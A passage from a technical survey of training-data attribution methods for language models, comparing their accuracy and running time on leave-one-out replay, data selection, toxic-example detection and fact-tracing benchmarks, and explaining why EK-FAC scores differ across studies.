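Small runs can be misleading because start-up takes much of the time. Bergson took 31 seconds to collect gradients for 500 documents with the 160-million-parameter model and 46 seconds with a 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model needs at least six times as many operations per token, so the gap would be much wider on a large corpus.

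### Accuracy and running time in dattri-LLM

Liu and colleagues compared methods by leave-one-out replay on three models, using one B200 GPU. Each entry in the table gives the average rank correlation and the time to score all 64 queries, excluding the training run. The EK-FAC results come from their own library, dattri-LLM, and the MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar results come from Bergson.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
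|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845, 19 min | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762, 28 s | 0.639, 103 s | 0.633, 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680, 10 s | 0.526, 51 s | 0.437, 73 s |
| MAGIC | 0.833, 21 min | out of memory | out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.773, 14 min | 0.275, 7.8 h | out of disk space |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664, 17 s | 0.434, 7.5 min | 0.402, 57 min |
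| EK-FAC, projected gradients | 0.699, 15 s | 0.420, 50 s | 0.303, 2.1 min |
| TrackStar | 0.523, 34 s | 0.332, 4.8 min | 0.374, 6.1 min |

The difference between 0.845 and 0.833 is too small to show that AdamW-influence is better than MAGIC. The researchers used one seed per model, and the 64 queries are not independent tests because they all share the same 50 removals. Three of the five researchers also helped develop AdamW-influence, though the replay test does not depend on any attribution method.

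On GPT-2, keeping fewer gradient entries reduced the running time much more than the accuracy. With ten subsets of 8,192 entries per layer, AdamW-influence kept 90% of its correlation and took about 1/40 of the time. Reducing the number of entries to 512 lowered the correlation on every model, most on OLMo-3-7B, where it fell by almost a third. The drop may be largest there because 512 entries are a smaller share of a larger layer.

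Similarly, projection with EK-FAC did no harm on GPT-2 but lowered the correlation from 0.402 to 0.303 on OLMo-3-7B. SOURCE was more accurate than EK-FAC on GPT-2 but much less accurate on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Results on GPT-2 therefore do not reliably predict which method, or how much compression, will work on a larger model.

### Why scores from different studies cannot be compared

EK-FAC scored 0.257, 0.394 and 0.664 on GPT-2 in three studies that used very different tests. Differences in software explain little of the variation in scores, since Bergson's version of EK-FAC scored 0.681 on the same test where dattri-LLM's scored 0.664.

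| | Quirke and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fine-tuning | From scratch | 16 further steps |
| Change to the data | Subsets | Random halves | One sequence removed |
| Training runs for the test | 400 | 500, averaged in fives | 50 replays |
| Queries | 50 | 487 | 64 |
| EK-FAC's score | 0.257 | 0.394 | 0.664 |

Averaging over seeds can explain only part of the gap. At the noise level that Vary and colleagues measured on GPT-2, using five models per subset instead of one would raise a score of 0.257 to about 0.29. The rest could come from the training data, training length or subset size, but the published scores do not separate these causes.

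Some studies also average attribution scores over several trained models, which raises LDS by removing noise from the predictions. A method can therefore score higher than another because its developers used more models. Vary and colleagues predicted the benefit of averaging over more GPT-2 models to within 0.005 from only two, so researchers could estimate what each method would score with the same number of models.

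### Independent benchmarks and simple alternatives

A benchmark can also test whether attribution helps with a practical task. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared existing methods on choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts.

In the pretraining-data experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model that had already trained for 10,000 or 30,000 steps trained for 200 more on the examples each method chose. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests and computation relative to using random data. MATES uses a small model trained to predict influence.

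| How the data was chosen | From 10,000 steps | From 30,000 steps | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.7% | 49.8% | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.5% | 50.3% | 1 |
| Classifier for educational value | 47.7% | 50.6% | 1.07 |
| MATES | 47.8% | 50.1% | 1.13 |
| RepSim | 47.5% | 50.2% | 4.3 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.6% | 50.3% | 11 |

Keyword search matched gradient similarity with about an eleventh of the computation, and the classifier did slightly better than both. The differences between methods are small, and 200 steps may be too few to show the benefit of choosing data based on what the model still has to learn. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for comparing methods in this way, using equal computation, and holds that attribution's distinctive contribution is explaining why certain data helps.

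When used to select data for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradient-based method LESS averaged 61.2% over three tests, below the 61.8% for random data. A weighted form of representation similarity reached 63.0% with about half of LESS's computation. These results conflict with the clear gains reported in the LESS paper, but that paper used a different model and different data.

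In a toxicity test, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and measured how well each method found them, using the area under the precision–recall curve. With the 8-billion-parameter model, RepSim scored 0.99, LESS scored 0.63, and WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect harmful text, scored 0.83. When the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, RepSim fell to 0.59 and LESS to 0.37, while WildGuard stayed at 0.82.

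A classifier is therefore the better choice for finding recognisably toxic text. But a method can score well on this task by finding a type of text, whether or not that text affected the model. In the bad-advice experiments, where every example was harmful, influence scores did better than a classifier.

Gradients did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training data, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that keyword search could no longer rely on matching words. For the 8-billion-parameter model, BM25 found 31% of the relevant examples in its top 50 results, and gradient cosine similarity found 63%. But RepSim also found 63%, without computing any training gradients.

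Yu and colleagues found the opposite for keyword search when the invented facts had distinctive names. They taught a model facts such as the fixed output of a made-up function, and spread each fact over 1 to 50 differently worded documents. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout. As the number of documents per fact rose, the share that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%.

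They traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). A token predicted with 99% probability therefore contributes only 1% as much as it would with the log-odds loss, even if it states the fact in question. Averaging over the whole document mixes this weak signal with the gradients of many irrelevant tokens.

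In one test with plain dot products, the method found 1% of the relevant documents. Switching to the log-odds loss alone raised this to 35%, counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens alone raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

If 50 documents state the same fact, a low influence score for one of them can still be correct, since removing it may change nothing. But the log-odds loss also improved results by up to 4.9 times in a separate retraining test. Choosing this loss in advance adds no gradient pass, but stored whole-document gradients can't be converted to it, because each is already a sum of its tokens' contributions.
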